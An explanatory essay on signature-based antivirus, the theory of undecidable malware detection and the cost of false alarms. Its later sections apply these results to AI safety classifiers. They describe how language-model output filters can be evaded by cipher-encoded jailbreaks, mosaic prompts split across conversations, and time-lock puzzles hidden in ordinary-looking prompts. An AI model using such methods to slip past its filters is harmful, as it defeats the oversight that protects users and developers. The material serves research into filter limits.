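# Signature-based malware detection, its record against new threats, and what that record predicts for AI safety classifiers

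## How signature-based antivirus works, and what makes a threat new to it

Antivirus software finds malicious programs (malware) on a computer and blocks or removes them. Its oldest method is to compare files with a database of signatures. A signature is a feature of known malware, which can be a fingerprint of a whole file, a run of bytes from inside it, or a rule that combines several such features. The scanner raises an alarm when a file matches a signature and lets every other file through, regardless of what the file would do when run.

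This suited the first computer viruses well. A virus is a program that spreads by attaching copies of itself to other programs, and the early ones made exact copies. *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how an analyst would take a newly caught virus, find a sequence of machine instructions that was unique to it and present in every copy, and add that sequence to the scanner's list. The scanner then searched every program on the disk for the listed sequences. By November 1996, virus writers had produced more than 10,000 viruses for DOS, the PC operating system of the day, and some no longer made exact copies.

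### From a captured file to an update

Signature-based antivirus starts with a sample, a copy of the malicious file that an analyst can examine. In *Automatic Generation of String Signatures for Malware Detection*, Griffin, Schneider and colleagues describe how the antivirus company Symantec got samples from customers and competing firms. Symantec saw more than a million distinct samples in 2008, more than in all earlier years combined. Cisco, the network company that maintains the free scanner ClamAV, asks users to submit any malware the scanner misses. Malware that reaches millions of machines soon reaches an analyst too, but a program aimed at a handful of victims may not for a long time, and Griffin and colleagues noted that malware authors were deliberately restricting distribution.

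An analyst or a program then picks the feature. According to *Automatic immune system for computers and computer networks*, an IBM patent, the chosen bytes must always reveal the virus where it is present and must seldom occur in anything else. Griffin and colleagues automated this choice with a system called Hancock, whose steps give a fair idea of what a human analyst weighs. Hancock translates a sample's machine code into readable instructions and examines every stretch of 48 bytes. A statistical model of harmless software gives the probability of each byte from the four bytes before it, and the product of the 48 probabilities estimates how likely the stretch is to appear in a harmless program. Hancock throws out the likely ones. It also throws out library code, the ready-made routines used in both harmless and malicious programs. Finally, it compares the malware files that share a stretch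 and drops the stretch if the files have little else in common, since it is then probably library code that the earlier filters missed.

Before releasing a signature, vendors test it against harmless files to check its false alarm rate, the share of harmless items that a detector flags. Symantec required a rate below 0.1% and regularly ran its signatures against several terabytes of harmless programs. The test's reliability depends on how well the vendor's collection represents the programs customers run. In the mid-1990s Symantec bought a method for choosing signatures that had worked well at IBM, but found that it produced many false alarms. Symantec's engineers attributed this to the difference in customers. IBM's antivirus ran mainly in companies, whose software was easy to collect, while home users run a much wider range of programs than any vendor can gather.

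The vendor then sends out the signature. Symantec was shipping updates to hundreds of millions of users several dozen times a day when Griffin and colleagues wrote. The scanner on each machine has to work fast, which limits how much of a file it can read. To save time, according to Nachenberg, many scanners followed a program from its entry point, the first instruction the computer executes, and searched only the code they reached. They could do this because almost all file viruses took control at the entry point.

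These steps take time, and they can't start until the malware is in circulation. The detection lag is the time between a threat's first appearance and the first signature that catches it. Automation can make the later steps very quick. *An immune system for cyberspace* (Kephart, Sorkin and Swimmer, 1997) presented an IBM system meant to derive and deploy a detection for an unknown virus within minutes. But those minutes are counted from when the system senses the virus, and a program that gives no sign of itself can go unnoticed for any length of time before then.

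Antivirus developers also remove old signatures. ClamAV's set had grown without limit since 2002, as had the cost of distributing it, so ClamAV (2025) announced that it would retire old signatures that no longer matched anything in its own or its partners' data. After the cut, its two main files were 85 and 22 megabytes, down from 163 and 62 in September (ClamAV, 2025). The developers have promised to restore a signature if attackers start using the old malware again. Until they do, a scanner that relies on the public set is no more likely to match that malware than a file nobody has ever analysed.

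### What a signature can match

The narrowest kind of signature is a file hash, a short number that a standard formula computes from a file's entire contents. Two different files almost never share a hash by accident, so false alarms are very rare. The ClamAV scanner's manual page *File hash signatures* recommends hashes only for malware that stays the same, because changing a single byte breaks the match. Hashes are nonetheless common. Griffin and colleagues report that most signatures in the scanners of their time were hashes, each typically covering one file. *Analyzing ClamAV Signatures* (Stevens, 2017) examines how ClamAV recognised a copy of Mimikatz, a well-known password-stealing tool, inside the NotPetya malware. The signature consisted of a hash, a file size and a name.

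ClamAV can also hash only part of a Windows program, either one section or the import table, which lists the outside functions the program uses. The signature still matches if other parts of the file change, but an import table hash also matches any unrelated program with an identical table.

A byte string is a fragment from inside the malware, and it matches any file that contains that fragment. Shorter strings occur in more malware but also in more harmless programs. Griffin and colleagues settled on 48 bytes after trials. An analyst can make a string match more files without shortening it by adding wildcards. ClamAV's *Body-based Signature Content Format* defines wildcards for any single byte, a gap of any length, and a gap whose length falls within a stated range.

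A rule combines several strings under logical conditions. ClamAV's *Logical signatures* describes rules that can join up to 64 fragments and can also require that a fragment be absent or occur a certain number of times, or that the file be a certain size. Cisco Talos, the Cisco group that develops ClamAV, gives the example of a rule for a worm called Godog. The rule requires a fragment of the code that mails the worm to the first 8,000 contacts in the victim's address book, plus at least one of four other fragments, including one from code that deletes a rival antivirus product's files. Each fragment can be fairly generic because a harmless program is unlikely to contain the required combination.

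A generic family signature is a string or rule chosen to cover many variants of one malware family, including variants not yet written. It is the only kind of signature with a real chance of catching something new, but it is hard to make. Hancock, which generates such signatures, was tested on 46,288 malware files from 2007 and 2008 to measure its detection rate, the share of malicious items that a detector flags. At loose settings it produced 1,650 single-string signatures that covered 14.1% of the files, and seven of them also matched harmless programs. Strict settings left 206 signatures, which matched no harmless programs but covered 4.4% of the files. Hancock had drawn the signatures from these same files, so the figures don't show how well it would detect later malware, where the rate would presumably be lower. Signatures made of several separate strings roughly doubled the coverage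 without false alarms, though the researchers checked them against a much smaller collection of harmless software. They suspected that malware writers had moved from a few families with many variants each to many families with few variants, leaving fewer variants for each family signature to catch.

### Changing the appearance and keeping the behaviour

Fred Cohen, who built an experimental virus in 1983 and did much of the first academic work on the subject, illustrated the method's weakness with a toy example. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) sketched a virus whose first line is "1234567". The virus looks for this line in other programs to tell which ones it has already infected. A defender can use the same line to detect the virus, by replacing the command that runs programs with one that refuses to run any program that starts with it. This stops the virus completely. An attacker who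 knows about the check can then change the line to "123456", and the virus will get past the defence and work exactly as before.

Cohen concluded that for any particular virus there is a scheme that detects it, but for any particular scheme there is a virus that evades it. Cohen also proved a separate, stronger result, that no program can correctly distinguish all viruses from all other programs. The attacker in the example needs to know what the scanner looks for, or at least whether it raises an alarm. This is usually easy to find out for a product on general sale, and Griffin and colleagues note that attackers can and do test new files on popular antivirus products.

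Changing one line by hand is slow, and virus writers soon automated the work. According to Nachenberg, the first stage was encrypted viruses, which scramble their body with a different key at each infection and carry a short routine to unscramble it. The body looks different every time, so a string taken from it is useless for detecting other copies. The unscrambling routine stays the same, so analysts took their strings from there. It often had only 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, and strings that short made false alarms more likely.

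Virus writers then varied the unscrambling routine too, creating polymorphic malware, which changes its appearance from copy to copy while doing the same thing. The polymorphic viruses that Nachenberg describes carry a "mutation engine" that writes a new unscrambling routine for each infection, so the file on disk contains no fixed string for a scanner to find. The more complex engines could produce billions of billions of billions of routines.

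A packer achieves something similar with less effort from the malware author. It compresses or encrypts a finished program and adds a small routine that restores the original in memory when the program runs. As Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues explain in *Software Transformations to Improve Malware Detection*, a scanner can see only the restoring routine, because the malicious code sits inside a block of scrambled data. A crypter is a packer made or sold to hide malware from antivirus. Ordinary packers have legitimate uses, such as making a program smaller, so a signature for the restoring routine would also flag every harmless program that went through the same packer. For that reason, Hancock never makes signatures from packed files, and its designers wanted a human to make any decision to block a packer outright.

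A scanner can undo the packing and then look for its strings. For known packers, this requires writing the reverse procedure, and ClamAV's 2011 manual lists ten packers that it could handle. For unknown packers and polymorphic viruses, Nachenberg describes emulation: the scanner runs the suspect file inside a simulated computer, waits for the file to restore its own body, and searches the simulated memory, where the old signature works again. Running each file for five minutes would expose almost every polymorphic virus but make the scanner unbearably slow. If the scanner stops too early, a virus that starts with enough pointless instructions can escape detection. In Hancock's biggest test, 59% of the malware was packed in a form that Symantec's own unpacking tools could not open.

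### Two meanings of "zero-day"

Malware is new to a signature-based scanner if no signature covers it when it first appears. How much it must differ from older malware depends on the signatures. Changing one byte of a known file is enough to evade a file hash. A good family signature may still detect a rewritten variant, so evading it takes a program from a family nobody has analysed or a disguise the scanner cannot undo. A count of "new" malicious files can therefore consist largely of old programs that have been repacked.

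Marketing often calls such files "zero-day malware", and engineers have picked up the usage. Griffin and colleagues, for example, write of "0-day protection" when they mean that a signature catches new variants. A zero-day vulnerability, by contrast, is a flaw in legitimate software that attackers exploit before anyone has publicly disclosed it. Most new malware doesn't need one, because attackers can exploit a known flaw or persuade the user to open the file. Attackers can also use a zero-day vulnerability to install a program that every scanner already has a signature for.

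### The rest of an antivirus product

MIT Technology Review's *The Antivirus Era Is Over* (2012) described antivirus products as comparing programs' code and activity with a database of signatures. Applying "signature" to activity stretches the term. Griffin and colleagues had already distinguished signature scanning from heuristic and behavioural detection, and treated all three as normal parts of antivirus software.

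The list has grown since. Microsoft names more than a dozen components in Defender, the antivirus that comes with Windows. Heuristic rules look for characteristics that resemble those of known malware without matching any one sample. Behaviour monitoring watches what a program does after it starts. Learned models, statistical classifiers trained on examples, run on the machine and return a verdict within milliseconds. When a file is unfamiliar, Defender can send the file or a description of it to larger models on Microsoft's servers. Those servers also hold reputation data on files, web addresses and senders, and can run a suspicious file in isolation to see what it does.

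These parts can catch a file that has no signature. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) reports that during an outbreak of the Emotet malware on 3 February 2018, a learned model on customers' machines flagged the files from the sequence of instructions they executed under emulation. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) claims more generally that Defender detects "a vast majority of new malware files at first sight". Both are a vendor's accounts of its own product. Like signatures, heuristic rules and learned models come from malware that somebody has collected, but they differ from signatures in how much other malware they can detect.

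An antivirus test result therefore depends a good deal on which parts of the product were running. Scanning a folder of files without opening them, on a machine with no internet connection, leaves out behaviour monitoring and everything on the vendor's servers, so the test may understate how well the product would protect a customer. The same test can overstate how much the signatures detect, because heuristics, emulation and the models on the machine are still running.

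## What theory proves about detecting malicious programs

Cohen's toy virus escaped its detector because the attacker knew which line the detector searched for. A better detector would defeat that trick, but Cohen proved that no detector can defeat every trick. The proof is only a few lines long and is easy to overinterpret.

### Cohen's proof

Cohen defines a virus as a program that can insert copies of itself, altered or not, into other programs. The definition does not mention harm, and one of Cohen's examples is a virus that asks the user's permission and then compresses program files to save disk space.

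Suppose somebody has written a perfect detector, D. It takes the text of any program, always finishes, and returns "virus" or "not a virus", correctly every time. Since D is a program, other programs can include it. An attacker can therefore write a program, which Cohen called CV for "contradictory virus", that works as follows:

1. CV runs D on CV's own text.
2. If D returns "not a virus", CV infects another program.
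3. If D returns "virus", CV infects nothing.

If D returns "virus", CV never infects anything, so it is not a virus and D is wrong. If D returns "not a virus", CV goes on to infect a program, so it is a virus and D is wrong. A perfect detector would be right about CV, so no perfect detector exists. Cohen had already set out this argument in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984).

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no procedure always finishes and gives the right answer. The best-known example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved it undecidable in the 1930s, and Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, derived Cohen's result from Turing's. Given any program P, one can build a new program that runs P and then infects a file. The new program redirects everything P writes to a temporary copy of the disk,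 so only the added step can infect anything. It is therefore a virus if P stops and harmless if P runs forever. A perfect virus detector would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Evans's version makes it clearer that the difficulty is determining whether the computer will ever run the infecting code, even when that code is in plain view. Antivirus emulators have a milder form of this problem when a virus starts with a long run of pointless instructions.

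Undecidability extends beyond infection. Rice's theorem, from 1953, establishes it for every property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves the version that matters most for malware, which concerns the actions a program takes. It also shows that running a harmful program for long enough will always reveal the harm, but no procedure can confirm every safe program as safe.

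### Whether the proof covers detection by behaviour

Cohen argued that watching what programs do is no better than reading their code. A virus only makes requests to the operating system that legitimate programs sometimes make too. Cohen's example was a compiler, which turns source code into runnable programs. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself writes an altered copy of itself into another program, which makes it a virus by Cohen's definition. It does this only when it receives certain source code. Cohen reasoned that a detector has to recognise that source code by its appearance to know when the compiler will act as a virus, and that perfect detection by appearance is impossible.

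This argument is weaker than the proof with CV because it generalises from a single example and assumes that the detector must reach a verdict before the program acts. Some behavioural detectors do work that way, running the suspect program in a simulated computer and watching it for a while before returning a verdict. The proof with CV already covers them, because it makes no assumption about how D arrives at its answer. If D simulates CV, the simulated CV starts D, which simulates CV again, and D must either stop early and guess or never finish. 3OHA's blog post *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) restricts the proof to detectors that never run the program, but I see no step that needs the restriction.

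A monitor, by contrast, lets the program run on the real computer and stops it when it attempts something forbidden, so it never has to predict what the program will do. Amer and colleagues proved that a monitor can stop every violation and nothing else, provided it has a definite list of forbidden actions, can observe every action and can stop any of them in time. Evans likewise saw no theoretical reason why behavioural detectors could not be perfect, but thought the practical difficulty was defining malicious behaviour precisely enough to stop all of it without also stopping useful programs.

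Cohen's compiler is still a problem for a monitor when the action is ordinary, such as writing a program file, and any harm lies in what the file contains. Amer and colleagues proved that no monitor can exactly enforce a rule that forbids delivering content of an undecidable kind. Infection depends partly on content, because the new copy may differ from the old one. Cohen proved separately that no procedure can always tell whether two programs are equivalent versions of the same virus. The proof uses two versions that each run the procedure on the pair. If it returns "equivalent", one prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If it returns "different", neither prints anything, so they behave identically. A monitor could avoid the problem by forbidding any change to a program file, but that would also block software updates.

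### A virus that defeats every detector

Cohen's proof builds a new program, CV, for each detector D, and D misclassifies it. CV contains D, and a different detector might classify CV correctly. Every virus could therefore still have a perfect detector written for it alone. David Chess and Steve White ruled this out in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000).

Their virus, W, has a replaceable part. In 3OHA's description, each copy of W starts by running this part on the copy's own text. If the result is "true", the copy stops. Otherwise it spreads and puts a randomly generated program in the replaceable part. This can be any program, including any detector written to catch W.

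Suppose a copy of W contains such a detector, C. If C returns "true" for this copy, the program stops without spreading, so it is not a virus and C has raised a false alarm. If C returns "false", the program spreads and C has missed a virus. C therefore fails on W, and the same argument applies to every other detector.

Chess and White's result also holds under a looser definition of detection. Under this definition, a detector for W must flag every copy of W and must not flag uninfected programs, but it may return any result for programs infected with some other virus. C fails this easier test too, because the program it wrongly flags is not infected with any virus.

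Chess and White nonetheless thought the result had little immediate impact on real-world virus detection. The main practical lesson they drew was that an analyst who has a copy of a virus may still be unable to write a detector for it that never raises a false alarm. If some false alarms are acceptable, a scanner can easily catch W by flagging every program with W's general structure. It will wrongly flag programs that have the structure but never spread, but hardly anyone has a reason to own such a program.

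### Detection that takes too long

A decidable question can still be impractical to answer if every known method takes too long. Computer scientists count a method as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast method can check the evidence for a "yes", whether or not a fast method can find that evidence. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. All known methods for solving NP-complete problems become impractically slow on some large cases.

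The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false in a way that makes the whole formula true. For example, "(A or B) and not A" is true when A is false and B is true. With 100 variables there are about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, far too many to try one by one.

In 2003, Diomidis Spinellis proved that reliably identifying a mutating virus of limited length is NP-complete. Chess and White had allowed W to contain programs of any size, whereas Spinellis considered a known virus of bounded length on a known type of computer, which is closer to what antivirus companies face. The proof turns a satisfiability problem into a virus. Each copy contains three things: the code that makes the next copy, a flag that starts as "false", and a counter that starts at zero. The copying code does the following:

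1. It reads the binary digits of the counter as values for the formula's variables.
2. It sets the flag to "true" if those values satisfy the formula, and otherwise leaves the flag as it was.
3. It adds one to the counter and writes the next copy.

After enough generations, the virus has tried every combination. Now take a file with the same copying code, the flag at "true" and the counter at its maximum. This file is a descendant of the original virus only if some combination satisfied the formula. A fast and reliable detector for the virus would therefore be a fast method for satisfiability. (Strictly, this construction shows that detection is at least as hard as satisfiability, which is the half of the claim that matters to a defender.)

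Mutation makes detection hard. A scanner can find a fixed string of M bytes in a program of N bytes in at most about N + M steps.

Spinellis also described a faster method, in which the scanner looks for the copying code and ignores the flag and the counter. Its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the file, but it will report some files as infected that no generation of the virus could have produced. Spinellis expected users to tolerate these errors, since harmless programs rarely match the pattern of a known virus. It was less certain that such shortcuts would keep working, because the more a virus varies, the shorter the part that stays fixed, and short patterns also occur in harmless files. Spinellis estimated that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music is likely to contain any given four-byte pattern.

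### What the theorems leave open

All of these results concern a detector that never misses a malicious program and never flags a harmless one. Avoiding only one of these errors is trivial, because a detector can block every program or pass every program. Useful detectors fall between these extremes, and how far they can lean towards blocking depends on how much harm false alarms do. In the same paper, Cohen suggested that defenders might be willing to flag many harmless programs and miss some viruses to catch many others.

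The theorems also set no error rate. Amer and colleagues proved that any detector for an undecidable property is wrong about infinitely many programs, but those can still be a negligible share of the programs people encounter. They proved a similar result for filters on the output of language models. For any pattern of ordinary use and any small tolerance, such as one in a million, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks a permitted output with a probability below that tolerance. The filter uses a finite list of outputs that accounts for nearly all ordinary use. It passes the permitted outputs on the list and blocks everything else. Allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run, works the same way. The proof shows that the list exists, but somebody still has to judge every item on it, and no single algorithm can do that for every possible list.

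A low average error is also less reassuring when an attacker chooses the input. Suppose attackers account for a share α of all uses, get something forbidden past the filter with probability σ, and cause a loss of at least λ each time they succeed. The expected loss per use is then at least α × σ × λ, however rarely the filter errs in ordinary use.

The theorems assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has, but this common objection doesn't help defenders much. A computer with finite memory has finitely many possible states, so a detector could in principle simulate a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state, after which the program would repeat itself forever. In practice the simulation would never finish. Even the tiny computer in Evans's example, with 16 kilobytes of memory, has 2<sup>131,072</sup> possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits (Evans's figure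 of 81 digits is a slip).

Undecidability also explains very little of what signature scanners miss. Whether a file contains a given string is decidable, so a scanner can always check this correctly. It misses malware when the string is hidden or when it has no signature for that malware. Cohen's theorem is consistent with a product that misses 1% of new malware and with one that misses 99%, so a product's miss rate has to be measured.

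### Undecidability and filters on language models

AI companies screen their systems with safety classifiers, models that check a system's inputs, outputs or actions and block those they classify as harmful. Many of these classifiers learn from examples instead of following rules that an analyst wrote. Cohen's theorem applies to a detector D however it was produced, so a trained classifier that always returns a verdict will be wrong about some programs.

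*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applied undecidability to the outputs of language models. Since these models write code, a company may want a filter that passes only programs that behave acceptably. By Rice's theorem, no filter can judge every program correctly. The theorem assumes programs of any length and computers with unlimited memory, assumptions that no deployed system meets. Glukhov and colleagues conceded that the result "does not technically apply" to real computers, though they thought that checking what programs do would remain hard in practice, as the history of malware detection suggests. Amer and colleagues made the concession precise. If a model's outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many, so a perfect filter exists in principle as an enormous lookup table.

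Glukhov and colleagues therefore proved another theorem that allows for limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, such as a cipher, to its answer. It also assumes that the filter sees only the answer and doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse. A disguised harmful text counts as harmful if the user can recover the original.

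Suppose the rules permit some texts and forbid others. For any permitted text, some reversible transformation produces it from a forbidden one. The filter cannot rule out that the user has asked for this transformation, so it must block the permitted text too. This applies to every permitted text, so the only consistent rules are to forbid everything or to permit everything.

Current systems meet some of these assumptions. Language models in 2023 often made mistakes when they transformed text, but a model that can run code does not make these mistakes with ordinary ciphers. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the paper, reports that GPT-4 Turbo could hold a conversation in cipher and return unsafe answers that other models did not recognise as harmful. But the theorem does not cover a filter that reads the user's request along with the answer, as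 Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged, and companies can use one.

The proof also assumes that the user can describe the transformation that disguises the output. A transformation that turns bomb-making instructions into a pancake recipe must itself contain the instructions, so a user who can describe it already knows them. Glukhov and colleagues noted that real attackers, who don't know the answer in advance, would have to rely on general-purpose transformations such as encryption. The result usually looks like gibberish, which a filter can block if the company is willing to lose some legitimate encoded text.

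The most practical point in *Position* concerns mosaic prompts, and it doesn't depend on the theory of computation. In a mosaic prompt, a user requests harmless-looking parts of something forbidden in separate conversations and then assembles them. A filter that judges each conversation separately never checks the assembled whole. The user has to know how the parts fit together, which limits who can do this. *Position* also cautions that, although undecidability guarantees that some programs will defeat any filter, attackers may have no reliable way of finding them.

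### Filters with less computing power than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how to hide a harmful request in a prompt that looks ordinary. The method uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. In the standard version, the maker multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get a number n. The puzzle is to take another number r and square it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. In symbols, the solution is r<sup>2<sup>t</sup></sup> mod n. Because the maker knows p and q, they can replace the huge exponent 2<sup>t</sup> with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which makes the calculation short. Cryptographers believe everyone else has to do all t squarings one after another, and that extra computers don't help.

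The attacker encrypts the harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key, then processes the puzzle and the encrypted request so that together they look like random digits. The attacker feeds these digits to a program that writes ordinary prompts and uses random digits to choose its words. The result reads like any other prompt. The target model works back from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs for far fewer than t steps cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

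The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. It also assumes that the filter has much less computing power than the model. Deployed filters often do, because a large filter is slow and expensive. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version, gives the example of Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. The theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings. That is true of a filter from an outside supplier, but a developer can give a filter access to its own model.

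Deployed systems are least likely to meet the assumption that the target model will recover the digits, solve the puzzle and follow the hidden request. Ball and colleagues built such a model for their proof and accepted that its behaviour may be "contrived". They proved that such models can exist, so no filter can work for every possible model, though a filter may still work for a particular one.

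To show that the danger is practical, Ball and colleagues also used simple ciphers to encode jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an AI system to give help its developers trained it to refuse. This raised the share that got past an older filter, Llama Guard 2, from 34% to between 66% and 88%. The result is weak support for the theorem, because a computer can undo a simple cipher almost instantly. The filter failed because it did not decode its input, not because decoding would have taken too much computation.

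Ball and colleagues proved a similar theorem about filters that read both the prompt and the model's answer. It holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, but it assumes that the harm in an answer emerges only later, through more computation than the filter can perform. Instructions for building a weapon don't fit that assumption well, because a reader who can use them straight away can usually recognise them, and so can a filter. Ball and colleagues agreed that filtering is trivial where harm is easy to recognise. They meant the theorem for harder cases, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain kinds of client.

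## Why false alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be

Cohen thought that defenders might accept many false alarms to catch more viruses. Whether they can tolerate that many depends on how rare malicious items are. If nearly everything a detector examines is harmless, even a very low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

People often overlook the base rate when they estimate probabilities, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. The base rate is the share of all items that are malicious or, in medicine, the share of people who are ill. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and a test gives the right answer for 99% of the ill and 99% of the healthy. Among a million people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are ill and about 10,000 of those who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

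### Axelsson's calculation

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this reasoning to intrusion detection systems, which search a network's logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen computers that write 1,000,000 log records a day. Attackers break in twice a day and leave traces in ten records each time. Axelsson counted every ten records as one event, so the base rate is two intrusions in the site's 100,000 daily events.

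Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all events that set off a real alarm, and the denominator adds the share that set off a false one. For a detector that catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the fraction is 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001), so about two-thirds of its alarms are real. The table shows how this fraction changes with the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

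| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1 | 66.7% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 1 | 58.3% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 100 | 2.0% |
| 70% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 | 100 | 1.4% |

The false alarm rate, f, matters far more than the detection rate, d. The ratio of real alarms to false ones is b / (1 − b) × d / f. The defender can't change b / (1 − b), the ratio of malicious to harmless inputs, which is about 1 to 50,000. Raising d from 70% to 100% improves the ratio of real to false alarms by only about 43%, while lowering f from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 improves it a hundredfold. For at least half the alarms to be real, f can't be much higher than b × d, which is at most 2 in 100,000 here.

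Overall accuracy can be high even when most alarms are false. The detector in the third row classifies 99.9% of all events correctly, but 98% of its alarms are false.

### What this means for heuristic detection

The same arithmetic applies to files. To catch malware that nobody has analysed, a vendor has to write looser rules, which also match more harmless programs. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson warned that making a pattern more general to catch more variations would immediately increase the risk of false alarms.

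Suppose a computer holds 100,000 files, two of them malicious, and a vendor loosens a rule so that its detection rate rises from 70% to 90%. If the false alarm rate also rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the share of flagged files that are malicious drops from 58% to 15%. The looser rule catches an average of 0.4 more malicious files and flags nine more harmless ones, so about 96% of the added alarms are false.

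Heuristics also work with a lower base rate of malware than the scanner as a whole, because signatures have already removed the known threats. If signatures catch nine out of ten malicious files, the base rate among the remaining files falls to about a tenth of what it was. A heuristic then needs a false alarm rate ten times lower to keep the same precision. Vendors tune behaviour monitors cautiously for similar reasons.

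*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes a loose rule reported by an analyst who monitored customers' networks. The rule looked for the words "drop table", a database command that attackers use to delete data. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off the alarm. The analyst thought the rule was poor but couldn't turn it off, because it might catch a real attack.

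Tests can understate how many false alarms a detector will raise. Axelsson described an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems. False alarms did not rise, but Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had changed the attacks and kept the harmless traffic much the same.

### False alarms from antivirus products

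On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released an update to detect a new virus, W32/Wecorl.a. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, the scanner mistook a core Windows file, svchost.exe, for the virus and quarantined it. According to Microsoft, affected machines shut down, lost their network connection or crashed. eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* reported that McAfee said the detection had passed its quality tests. The company later blamed a recent change to its testing setup.

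Companies often used a central McAfee tool to update all their machines. According to DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, this seems to have spread the faulty file faster, and the tool couldn't deliver the correction to machines that had lost their network connection. InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* describes one multinational where 50,000 PCs kept rebooting and each needed a technician. A computer forensics executive quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* estimated about 30 minutes of work per PC, which would come to 25,000 hours for that company. About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery, according to the Deccan Herald's *McAfee antivirus program goes berserk*.

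McAfee estimated that the update had affected 0.5% of its corporate customers, according to eWeek's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*. The scanner was wrong about only one distinct file, but every Windows XP machine had that file and needed it. The incident is better evidence of the damage a false alarm can do than of a trade-off with sensitivity, because the cause was a failure of testing and the detection targeted a specific virus.

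AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) provides more direct evidence on the trade-off. In March 2026, the testing lab ran 20 consumer products against 10,000 malware samples and a set of harmless files. The products stopped between 99.09% and 99.98% of the malware. False alarms ranged from 2 for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda, with an average of 14. The lab didn't report the size of the harmless set, so these counts can't be converted to rates. They also don't show the products' precision on a home computer, where malware makes up a far smaller share of files than in the test.

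AV-Comparatives penalises products with more than ten false alarms. F-Secure and TotalAV had the highest protection rate but missed the top award because each had 19 false alarms. In an appendix, *Details of False Alarms* (2026), the lab says that a vendor willing to use lax rules can effortlessly get a high malware score.

Across the 20 products, though, more false alarms did not go with better protection. Panda had the most false alarms and the second-lowest protection rate, while Kaspersky did very well on both measures. A better detector can improve both at once. The trade-off arises when a vendor adjusts the sensitivity of a given detector. Three products come close to showing this because they share a scanning engine made by Avira. F-Secure and TotalAV each missed 2 of the 10,000 samples and had 19 false alarms, while Fortect missed 5 and had 10. Eight of the nine false alarms that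 Fortect avoided had names beginning with "HEUR", presumably for "heuristic". The difference of three missed samples is small, and the products may differ in other ways, but these results are what one would expect if Fortect used less sensitive settings.

### How people respond to alarms

Axelsson argued that security staff would learn to ignore alarms from a detector with low precision. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so Axelsson relied on studies of places such as power stations and paper mills. The studies suggested that most operators lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false.

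Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres, the teams that monitor organisations' networks, and interviewed 21. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms and 2 disagreed. The 99% in the paper's title is one analyst's estimate. Most of these alarms were what another interviewee called "benign triggers", where the rule works as intended but the activity has a legitimate explanation, such as a company knowingly keeping an outdated version of Java. This may help to explain why staff in an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues did not consider false alarms a serious problem, although analysts still have to look at benign triggers.

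In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 14.4 million alerts from network monitoring at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications between December 2020 and July 2022. Successful attacks caused 0.01% of the alerts, failed attempts 27% and benign triggers at least 49%. The researchers couldn't determine the cause of the rest. Precision is therefore 0.01% if only successful attacks count as correct alarms, or at least 27% if failed attempts count too.

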